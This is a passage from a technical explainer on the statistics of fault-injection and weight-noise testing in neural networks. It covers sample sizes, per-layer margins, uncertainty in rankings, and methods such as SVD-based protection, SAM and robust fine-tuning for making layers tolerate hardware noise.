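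With an unlimited number of possible faults, a 1% margin would need t²p(1 − p)/e² = 16,641 trials. The rest of the formula is the finite-population correction, which lowers n when the sample is a large share of all the faults. The correction makes almost no difference for ResNet-20, which needs 16,625 trials, so a larger network needs hardly any more. MobileNetV2, a larger image classifier with 141,029,376 possible faults, needs 16,639.

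### Too few trials in small layers

Each layer receives a share of the 16,625 trials roughly in proportion to its size. The table shows the resulting margins of error for some of ResNet-20's 20 layers, assuming p = 0.5.

| Layer | Possible faults | Trials from the network-wise sample | Margin for that layer | Trials needed for a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27,648 | 27 | 25 points | 10,389 |
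| Second | 147,456 | 143 | 11 points | 14,954 |
| One of the five largest | 2,359,296 | 2,284 | 2.7 points | 16,524 |
| Last | 40,960 | 40 | 20 points | 11,834 |

For the first layer, the margin is 2.58 × √(0.25/27), or 0.248. The correction matters here because 10,389 trials cover more than a third of the layer's possible faults.

Real failure rates are usually far below 50%, which narrows the margin, but the usual calculation can mislead with so few trials. If the first layer's true failure rate were 1.16%, the same as the whole network's, about 73% of samples of 27 faults would contain no failures. For those samples, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the layer could never fail. An exact binomial calculation shows that a failure rate of up to 18% is compatible with zero failures in 27 trials at 99% confidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of normal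 approximation for small samples and finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also perform poorly. It recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited frequentist ones.

A layer with twice that failure rate would still show no failures in 53% of samples, so 27 trials can't reliably distinguish it from an average layer.

### The check against every possible fault

Ruospo and colleagues checked their sample estimates against the true failure rates by simulating every possible fault in both networks, with 10,000 test images per fault. This took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 for MobileNetV2. The true failure rate was 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. Half of all the faults hold a bit at the value it already has and change nothing, so about 2.3% of the faults that alter a ResNet-20 weight cause a failure.

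The table compares four sampling methods, each designed for a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence. The margins are averages over the layers, in percentage points.

| Sampling | ResNet-20 trials | Average margin | MobileNetV2 trials | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-wise | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 3.28 |
| Layer-wise | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
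| The same, data-aware | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

With the network-wise sample, ResNet-20's average margin of error per layer is larger than the failure rate. The layer-wise sample reduces that margin to 0.19 points but takes 18.5 times as many trials, because most layers need almost as many trials as the whole network. At the speed of the exhaustive run, about 5.4 faults a second, the network-wise sample would take under an hour and the layer-wise sample would take 16 hours.

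The smaller MobileNetV2 margins are hard to believe. The layer-wise sample has about 15,500 trials per layer. At a failure rate of 1.1%, the formula gives a margin of 0.22 points, which is close to the ResNet-20 result. In their later paper, Ruospo and colleagues needed about 66 million trials to get every layer of MobileNetV2 within 0.01 points.

The network-wise sample still estimates the network's overall failure rate within the 1% margin, because every trial draws from the same full list of faults and so has the same chance of causing a failure. The margin doesn't hold for any one layer, because layers have different failure rates and each gets only some of the trials. Ruospo and colleagues compare this to checking seat belts at a roadside checkpoint, where drivers under 20 may be less likely to wear one than drivers in their fifties. A random sample of drivers gives the overall rate,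 but it may include too few young drivers to estimate their rate.

One of the later network-wise campaigns on ResNet-20 measured a failure rate of 1.10% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, and the true value of 1.16% was within that margin. The claim in *DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) that applying the formula to an entire network gives inaccurate results is therefore too broad.

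### Getting the same margin with fewer trials

The cautious choice of p = 0.5 requires far more trials than necessary when failures are rare. At p = 0.0116, a 1% margin takes about 760 trials instead of 16,625. The later methods all save trials by replacing 0.5 with a value closer to the true failure rate.

**Data-aware sampling** estimates p for each bit position before the campaign. Ruospo and colleagues calculate how much flipping that bit changes the network's weights on average, then convert the result to a p between 0 and 0.5. Flipping the lowest bits barely changes a weight, so those bits need few trials. The method cut the bit-by-bit campaign on ResNet-20 from 4,885,760 trials to 207,837. A poor estimate of p doesn't bias the measured failure rate, but it may make the margin of error wider than planned.

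In **iterative sampling**, the tester estimates p during the campaign. In an example from Ruospo and colleagues, the tester starts with 670 faults, enough for a 5% margin at p = 0.5. The measured failure rate is 1.32%, which narrows the margin to 1.14 points. Another 206 faults reduce it to 0.98 points, and the campaign stops at 876 trials. Over ten runs, the average was 980 trials instead of 16,625.

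The iterative method, when applied to each layer separately, needed 15,416 trials for ResNet-20 instead of 307,650, and 41,891 for MobileNetV2. The reported 99.71% saving for MobileNetV2 is relative to the 14.9 million trials of the bit-by-bit campaign. The saving is 95% relative to the layer-wise campaign.

These smaller campaigns give each layer a margin of just under one percentage point, which is too wide to rank layers whose failure rates are around 1%. The layer-wise campaign had a much narrower margin only because the cautious p made it run more trials than necessary. Even with the iterative method, getting every layer of ResNet-20 within 0.1 points takes about 1.1 million trials. Getting within 0.01 points takes 14 million, or 81% of all possible faults, while data-aware sampling takes 11.5 million. In a small layer, such a narrow margin requires testing almost every fault, so repeatedly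 stopping to recalculate saves little.

**TreeFI**, which Bires and colleagues published in September 2026, also considers the value a fault corrupts. Flipping the same bit can have very different effects on two similar weights. In the 32-bit format, for example, flipping one of the middle exponent bits turns 0.005 into 1.28 but 0.01 into 0.00004.

For each layer and bit position, TreeFI divides the weights into ranges in which a flip has a similar effect on the stored number. It does this with a regression tree, which looks for the best places to split the values, and without running the network. The number of trials in range k is proportional to

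W_k √(r_k(1 − r_k))

where W_k is the share of the layer's weights in that range and r_k is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change. Common ranges with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most trials. TreeFI then multiplies each range's measured failure rate by W_k and adds up the results, so that heavily sampled ranges don't distort the total.

Bires and colleagues compared the three methods on weight faults in two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet8 and RepVGG-A0, and a small image transformer, DeiT-Tiny:

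| Network and layers tested | Data-aware trials | Iterative trials | TreeFI trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 | 1,043,629 | 79,426 |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 1,560,584 | 62,063 |
| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 | 694,557 | 48,465 |

TreeFI needed 6.4 to 17.9 times fewer trials than data-aware sampling. On RepVGG-A0, this reduced the running time from over 34 hours to under two. The paper's largest reduction, 72.1-fold, is for activation faults, where TreeFI helps more because the values vary more.

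For weight faults, TreeFI's average failure rates differed from those of the other two methods by less than 0.05 points, but the only comparison with an exhaustive campaign was for activation faults in ResNet8.

The iterative method did worse than data-aware sampling here, although it usually did better in the tests by Ruospo and colleagues. One likely reason is that they ran it on whole layers, whereas this comparison ran it separately on every bit position in each layer. That required a first batch of trials for each position, including the many that almost never cause a failure.

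*DeepVigor+* replaces much of the simulation by calculating how large an error must be to change the network's answer, and how often a bit flip would cause an error that large. Ahmadilivani and colleagues report 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer simulations than data-aware sampling, with an average error below 1%. That may be accurate enough to compare networks roughly, but an error of nearly one point would be too large to rank the layers of ResNet-20.

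### How many seeds a noise test needs

In a noise test, each seed is one trial. Running more seeds makes a whole-network result more precise, but the result still can't be used to rank the layers.

The number of seeds depends on how much the score varies between draws. If its standard deviation is s, the margin of error on the average of n seeds is

t s / √n

For small n, t comes from Student's t-distribution. At 95% confidence it is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.09 for 20. If the standard deviation s of accuracy across draws is 4 percentage points, three seeds give a margin of 9.9 points and 20 give 1.9. If s is the same for one layer as for the whole network, both need the same number of trials to reach a given margin, so a sweep of 40 layers takes 40 times as many trials as one whole-network test.

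Detecting rare failures takes more seeds than estimating an average. At OPT-125M's failure rate of 5.2% under random bit flips, three draws would include no bad failures 85% of the time. A manufacturer that wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of its chips will pass must simulate 59 chips without a failure, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

More seeds can't make up for a small test set. In the picture-naming study, which used 50 seeds, the correlation between the model's difficulties and the patients' ranged only from 0.488 to 0.508 across seeds. But when Yang and colleagues resampled the 175 pictures, the 95% interval ran from 0.374 to 0.605, and only more pictures would narrow it.

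Pairing the trials can make comparisons more precise at no extra cost. If two results have variances σ_j² and σ_k² and covariance σ_jk, their difference has variance

σ_j² + σ_k² − 2σ_jk

If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance of the difference between two scores is 32 for independent draws and 6.4 for draws with a correlation of 0.8, so the tester needs only a fifth as many seeds with the correlated draws. Reusing the same noise works well for comparing two noise levels and for all-but-one tests. It helps less when comparing layer 3 alone with layer 20 alone, because the same random numbers would perturb unrelated weights. In that case, the tester should at least use the same test questions for both layers.

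### How certain a ranking is

A ranking of layers hides how close the results were. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) describes a simple way to show the uncertainty:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each layer's damage. For 95% confidence in the whole ranking of L layers, each interval needs a confidence level of 100 − 5/L percent.
2. For each layer, count the others whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its best possible rank is one more than that number.
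3. Count the layers whose intervals lie entirely below its own. Its worst possible rank is L minus that number.

In the invented four-layer classifier, adding noise of 0.1 to layer A, B, C or D lowers accuracy by 10, 2, 1 or 0 points, respectively. If the standard deviation is 3 points for each layer, then with 20 seeds each confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either way. A is clearly the most fragile, but B, C and D could each be second, third or fourth.

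*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) instead uses intervals for the differences between results, which lets it take advantage of pairing. Its example ranks 37 countries by their students' maths scores, but the same method would work for layers. Twelve countries could be in the true top five, and the United Kingdom, ranked 13th, could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. The ends of the ranking were more certain than the middle, and Colombia was almost certainly last.

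The layer that looks most fragile in a sweep may also rank first partly by chance. Suppose all 40 layers of a model are equally fragile and accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds. With three seeds per layer, the worst-scoring layer will on average appear 5 points more fragile than it is. With 20 seeds, the average overestimate is still 1.9 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects the confidence interval for the selected result, even when the results depend on each other. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection and then corrects for it, which gives shorter intervals than earlier methods. The easiest remedy for a layer sweep is to retest the most fragile layers with new seeds and report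 only the new results.

### A budget for a 40-layer model

The main whole-network curve from Feng and colleagues covers seven noise levels and required 7 × 3 × 1,319 = 27,699 answers. The table applies the same design to a hypothetical 40-layer language model that takes one second per answer.

| Test | Perturbed models | Answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-network curve, 3 seeds | 21 | 27,699 | 7.7 hours |
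| Whole-network curve, 20 seeds | 140 | 184,660 | 2.1 days |
| Full layer sweep, 3 seeds | 840 | 1,107,960 | 12.8 days |
| Full layer sweep, 20 seeds | 5,600 | 7,386,400 | 85 days |
| Layer sweep in stages | 381 | 277,340 | 3.2 days |

The staged sweep saves time by using fewer questions and one noise level until the tester has a shortlist of layers. To choose the level, the tester first tries all seven on three layers, with one seed and 300 questions. The tester then runs all 40 layers at that level with five seeds, again using 300 questions, and retests the eight that do worst with 20 new seeds and all 1,319 questions.

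The shortlist of eight layers can miss a fragile one. If one layer loses 5 points more accuracy than the others, the others are equally fragile, and accuracy varies by 4 points between seeds, the fragile layer has about a 3% chance of being left off the shortlist. If it loses only 2 points more, the chance is about 40%.

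## Deciding which layers to protect or retrain

A tester can use a layer sweep to find the weakest layer and protect it, for example by computing it on digital hardware. If the network does poorly when all its layers are perturbed together, a broader remedy may be needed, such as retraining it to tolerate noise. After either change, the network may pass the test that prompted the change but fail the other, so the tester should rerun both.

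### Protecting one projection in Mamba

In *HPD*, Feng and colleagues first tested how noise affects whole Mamba models. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 0.05, the perplexity of the smallest, 130-million-parameter model rose from about 36 to 45. Larger models had lower perplexity without noise, and it rose less as noise increased. Feng and colleagues think the extra parameters act as a buffer against noise, but the models may also differ in the size of their weights, which changes how much a given amount of noise harms them.

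Their sweeps singled out the output projection and the last few blocks, so they changed only the last output projection. They split its matrix W by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

W = UΣVᵀ

The analog chip stores the product UΣ, and digital hardware applies V exactly. The table shows how much of the rise in perplexity caused by noise this removed. Mamba2 is a later version of the model.

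| Model | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 84.93% | 88.12% | 90.34% |
| Mamba, 370 million | 57.13% | 12.60% | 7.37% |
| Mamba, 790 million | 38.29% | 57.06% | 63.71% |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion | 36.38% | 11.32% | 5.56% |
| Mamba2, 130 million | 99.57% | 35.14% | 25.69% |
| Mamba2, 370 million | 51.81% | 32.44% | 25.10% |
| Mamba2, 780 million | 85.51% | 23.17% | 22.85% |
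| Mamba2, 1.3 billion | 91.53% | 97.18% | 78.49% |

The paper's claim to cut perplexity "by up to 99.57%" refers to this share of the rise. Perplexity itself was still 37.21 in that case.

The block sweep used the 130-million-parameter Mamba, where the correction worked consistently well. The correction helped some of the other models much less, so a sweep of one model is a poor guide to which layer to protect in another, even within the same family.

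Feng and colleagues don't state which weights were noisy in these tests, so it is unclear whether they measured the gain under whole-model noise. The results also don't match the whole-model curve. At a noise level of 0.05, the smallest Mamba had a perplexity of 35.78 after correction, with 9.66% of the original rise remaining. Its clean perplexity must have been below 33.64, the corrected value at the lowest noise level, so the remaining rise was at least 2.14. That makes the full rise at least 22 and the uncorrected perplexity above 55, while the whole-model curve reaches only about 45.

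If only the last output projection was noisy, the table shows how well the correction repairs that layer, but not how much noise the whole model can tolerate with the correction. Testing that would require adding the same noise to every analog matrix, with and without the correction.

Computing the whole layer digitally might be simpler and work better, since it would remove all of the layer's noise. If W is square, V has as many entries as W, so applying V digitally already takes as many multiplications. Feng and colleagues compare their method only with the uncorrected models. A rotation doesn't shrink errors, so if every weight has equal, independent noise, splitting a square matrix would leave the typical error unchanged. The gains probably depend on the shape of the matrix or on how Feng and colleagues scaled the noise.

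### When protecting the worst layer barely helps

For small random noise, the average rises in loss from separate layers roughly add up and grow with the square of the noise. If one layer causes a share s of the total, protecting it completely multiplies the whole network's tolerance by

1 / √(1 − s)

Suppose two networks have 24 layers each, and the engineer accepts a rise in loss of 0.1. The first four rows of the table give the rise in loss at a noise level of 0.1.

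| | Even network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the worst layer only | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| Noise in any other single layer | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Noise in all 24 layers | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise in all except the worst | 0.092 | 0.023 |
| Tolerance before protection | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Tolerance after protection | 0.104 | 0.209 |

In the even network, the worst layer is twice as fragile as any other, so a sweep with enough seeds would clearly rank it first. But it causes only 8% of the damage, and protecting it raises the tolerance by 4%. In the uneven network, protecting the worst layer more than doubles the tolerance.

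To double the tolerance of the even network, the engineer would have to remove three quarters of the damage, which means protecting 18 of the 24 layers. Retraining would probably be more practical. If it reduced the damage from every layer by a third, the tolerance would rise to 0.122, slightly more than the engineer would get by protecting the seven worst layers.

### Training a network to tolerate weight changes

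Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains a network against a worst-case change to its weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by adding ρg/‖g‖.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

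This takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one. It favours weights surrounded by other settings with low loss, because each update depends on the loss a short distance away.

The perturbation covers the whole network, but its size differs between layers. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026) show in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that each block's share of ρ, the total length of the perturbation, is proportional to its gradient norm. In the earlier two-layer example, with gradient norms of 3 and 4, a total length of 0.05 gives layer A a perturbation of length 0.03 and layer B one of 0.04.

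These shares depend on a single batch and can be noisy. Huang, Deng and Pang therefore keep a running average of each block's squared gradient norm and divide the budget in proportion to that average. If the two norms stayed at 3 and 4, the averages would be 9 and 16, and the perturbations would have lengths of 0.025 and 0.044. The combined perturbation would still have a length of 0.05, but more of it would go to the more sensitive layer.

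Random noise can replace the worst-case change during training. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two on ResNet-18, scaling the noise to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy after training with random noise.

| Noise in training | No noise in the test | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
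| None | 79.31% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| 0.03 | 78.96% | 75.82% | 67.97% | 52.57% |
| 0.05 | 78.69% | 76.26% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| 0.06 | 78.04% | 75.97% | 71.04% | 59.27% |
| 0.08 | 77.05% | 75.15% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

Training with noise of 0.06 raised accuracy by 14.8 points at a test noise of 0.05 and lowered it by 1.3 points when the test had no noise. The best training noise was always somewhat stronger than the test noise. Its advantage over training with noise equal to the test noise was negligible at a test noise of 0.02 but reached 2 points at 0.07.

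SAM did better than any level of random training noise when the test noise was small, but did poorly when the test noise was large. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the poor results to large training perturbations, which can leave gradients too small to learn from. Increasing the perturbation gradually during training helped both SAM and training with random noise.

### Stronger perturbations in the early layers

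Training can also deliberately perturb some layers more than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* to fix a problem in adversarial training, which makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on images altered to raise its loss. A fast version calculates each alteration in one step, but accuracy against stronger, multi-step attacks can drop from its peak to almost zero within a few updates, even though the network still resists one-step attacks.

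To find where the collapse starts, Lin and colleagues added random noise to the weights of layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 of an image classifier, one layer at a time. Before the collapse, the early layers tolerated noise better than the later ones. The early layers were the first to become sensitive during the collapse, and they were the most sensitive after it. A test run before the collapse would therefore have identified the wrong layers to protect or retrain.

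They blame the collapse on a few large weights in the early layers, which let the network resist one-step attacks without becoming robust to stronger ones. Removing large weights from the first five layers at a rate of 10% cut accuracy against one-step attacks by 22 points, while accuracy against multi-step attacks recovered only to 2.65%. These weights were therefore involved in the collapse, but removing them at that rate didn't undo most of the damage.

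Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation, moves each layer in the harmful direction by a fraction λ_l of its weights' length:

λ_l = β (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ)

Here β sets the overall strength and γ controls how quickly it falls with depth. Lin and colleagues set γ to 0.3. In a 17-layer network, the first layer then gets the full β, the second 35% of it, the fifth 16% and the last 0.6%. Unlike SAM, the method leaves the perturbation in the weights after each update, so perturbations accumulate.

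The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Lin and colleagues searched for the best strength of each kind of weight perturbation.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training alone | 73.67% | 0.00% |
| With uniform weight perturbation, removed after each update | 88.47% | 0.00% |
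| With uniform weight perturbation, left in the weights | 30.00% | 12.53% |
| With layer-aware perturbation, left in the weights | 64.83% | 15.69% |
| Slower training with ten-step attacks | 67.61% | 21.98% |

Leaving a uniform perturbation in the weights prevented the collapse but ruined clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to unnecessary perturbations in the later layers. Perturbing only the first layer failed to prevent the collapse, so the best choice was to perturb more than the first layer, but not all layers equally.

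The layer-aware method makes fast training take about 7% longer, while training with ten-step attacks takes five times as long as the layer-aware method. The method helps less when fast training wouldn't collapse without it. With another version of fast training, it raised accuracy under attack only from 18.58% to 19.55%.

These accuracies measure resistance to altered images, not to weight noise. The study also plots the loss under weight noise and finds that individual layers became less sensitive. But its "whole model" plot adds noise to the image instead of the weights, so it can't show whether the network would tolerate noise in every layer on a chip.

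### Perturbing only the normalisation parameters

The earlier paper *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* narrows the scope of SAM by perturbing only the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers, usually about 0.1% of its parameters. Each training step first moves these few parameters in the direction that increases the loss, then updates all the network's parameters.

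The table compares three ways of training a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the largest rise in loss found when every weight in the network could change by up to about 0.5%, after correcting for the scale of the scores.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Worst rise in loss found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.71% | 0.201 |
| SAM on all parameters | 83.11% | 0.139 |
| SAM on normalisation parameters only | 84.19% | 0.296 |

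The narrower method produced the network with the highest accuracy on new images, but that network was also the most fragile under worst-case weight changes, even more than one trained the ordinary way. An engineer who chose this method to make a network tolerate weight errors could make it less tolerant instead. The study's main aim was accuracy on new data, and only the whole-network weight test revealed the fragility.

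Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave an accuracy of only 80.97%, so the small number of parameters can't explain the gain. On the larger ImageNet task, the narrower method did better with some versions of SAM and worse with another.

*Momentum-SAM* (2024) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and again found higher accuracy with the narrower scope, by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three image classifiers. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) saves computing time by perturbing and updating a different sample of layers at each step, with large-gradient layers more likely to be chosen.

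### Fine-tuning the least critical module

A sweep can also identify layers that are safe to change. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, wanted to recover some of it without losing robustness. Their method, RiFT, has three steps:

1. For each module, search for the weight change that most increases the loss on adversarial images. The change can be up to 10% as long as the module's own weights, and all other modules keep their trained values.
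2. Fine-tune the module with the smallest increase, using ordinary images.
3. Try points on the line between the old and new weights, and choose the one with the highest ordinary accuracy that loses no more than 0.1 points of adversarial accuracy.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change found for one module lowered adversarial accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst found for another lowered it by 53.03 points, almost all of the network's original 53.63%. Fine-tuning only the least critical module raised ordinary accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44% and left adversarial accuracy almost unchanged at 53.65%.

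Extending the same treatment to several modules did less well:

| Modules fine-tuned | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Three least critical | 83.59% | 52.22% |
| Five least critical | 83.70% | 52.35% |
| Most critical | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Fine-tuning the two least critical modules reduced robustness as much as fine-tuning the most critical one. Zhu and colleagues note that they scored each module with the others held constant, so the scores may not predict the effect of changing several at once.

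The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. The result for the least critical module includes the third step, but the other fine-tuned networks can't have followed the same rule, because they all lost more than 0.1 points. Zhu and colleagues also plot the line between the old and new weights for single modules, and only the least critical one kept its robustness. A similar plot for two or more modules would show whether the loss came from fine-tuning more modules or from skipping the third step.

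In later work, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani choose layers during adversarial training, using gradients to decide which weights to update and which to preserve (*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, 2024). *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) uses nearly the same one-module score as RiFT to choose several layers at once, so testing the chosen layers together is especially important for that method.

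It sometimes makes sense to retrain the most fragile parameters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) selects the 5% of parameters most important for robustness and fine-tunes them on adversarial images. This method is meant to add robustness, whereas RiFT is meant to preserve the robustness a network already has. The selection depended little on the attack, since the sets chosen with four different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%.

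### Protect, retest and repeat

An engineer preparing a network for noisy hardware can combine the two scopes as follows:

1. Run the whole-network test and record the tolerance. If it already meets the target, stop.
2. Sweep the layers with the same noise per weight, at a level near the tolerance. Retest the worst few with new seeds.
3. Estimate the worst layer's share of the total damage and use 1/√(1 − s) to predict the gain from protecting it. If the gain is too small to be worth the cost, consider retraining the whole network or reducing the noise everywhere.
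4. Protect the worst layer, for example by moving it to digital hardware or storing it in more bits.
5. Rerun the whole-network test with noise in every layer that is still exposed. Reuse the earlier random errors for those layers.
6. If the tolerance is still too low, repeat the sweep and protect the next layer. Use new random errors for the final test.

The prediction in step 3 assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each layer, so if the measured gain differs from the prediction, the engineer should trust the measurement.

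If the engineer has only made one layer's weights exact, repeating the sweep in step 6 with the same noise will give the same results for the other layers, because the earlier sweep already tested them with that layer intact. In that case, an all-but-one test of the exposed layers is more useful for choosing which one to protect next.

The engineer needs to run a full sweep again after retraining because the weights have changed. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values in image classifiers trained in different ways. One convolutional layer had an average criticality of 36% across the models, but 95% in a model trained with a particular method of altering images. Adversarial training also made layers more critical on average, and stronger training attacks increased the effect. Retraining can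 therefore change which layer is weakest, even if the network as a whole has become more tolerant.
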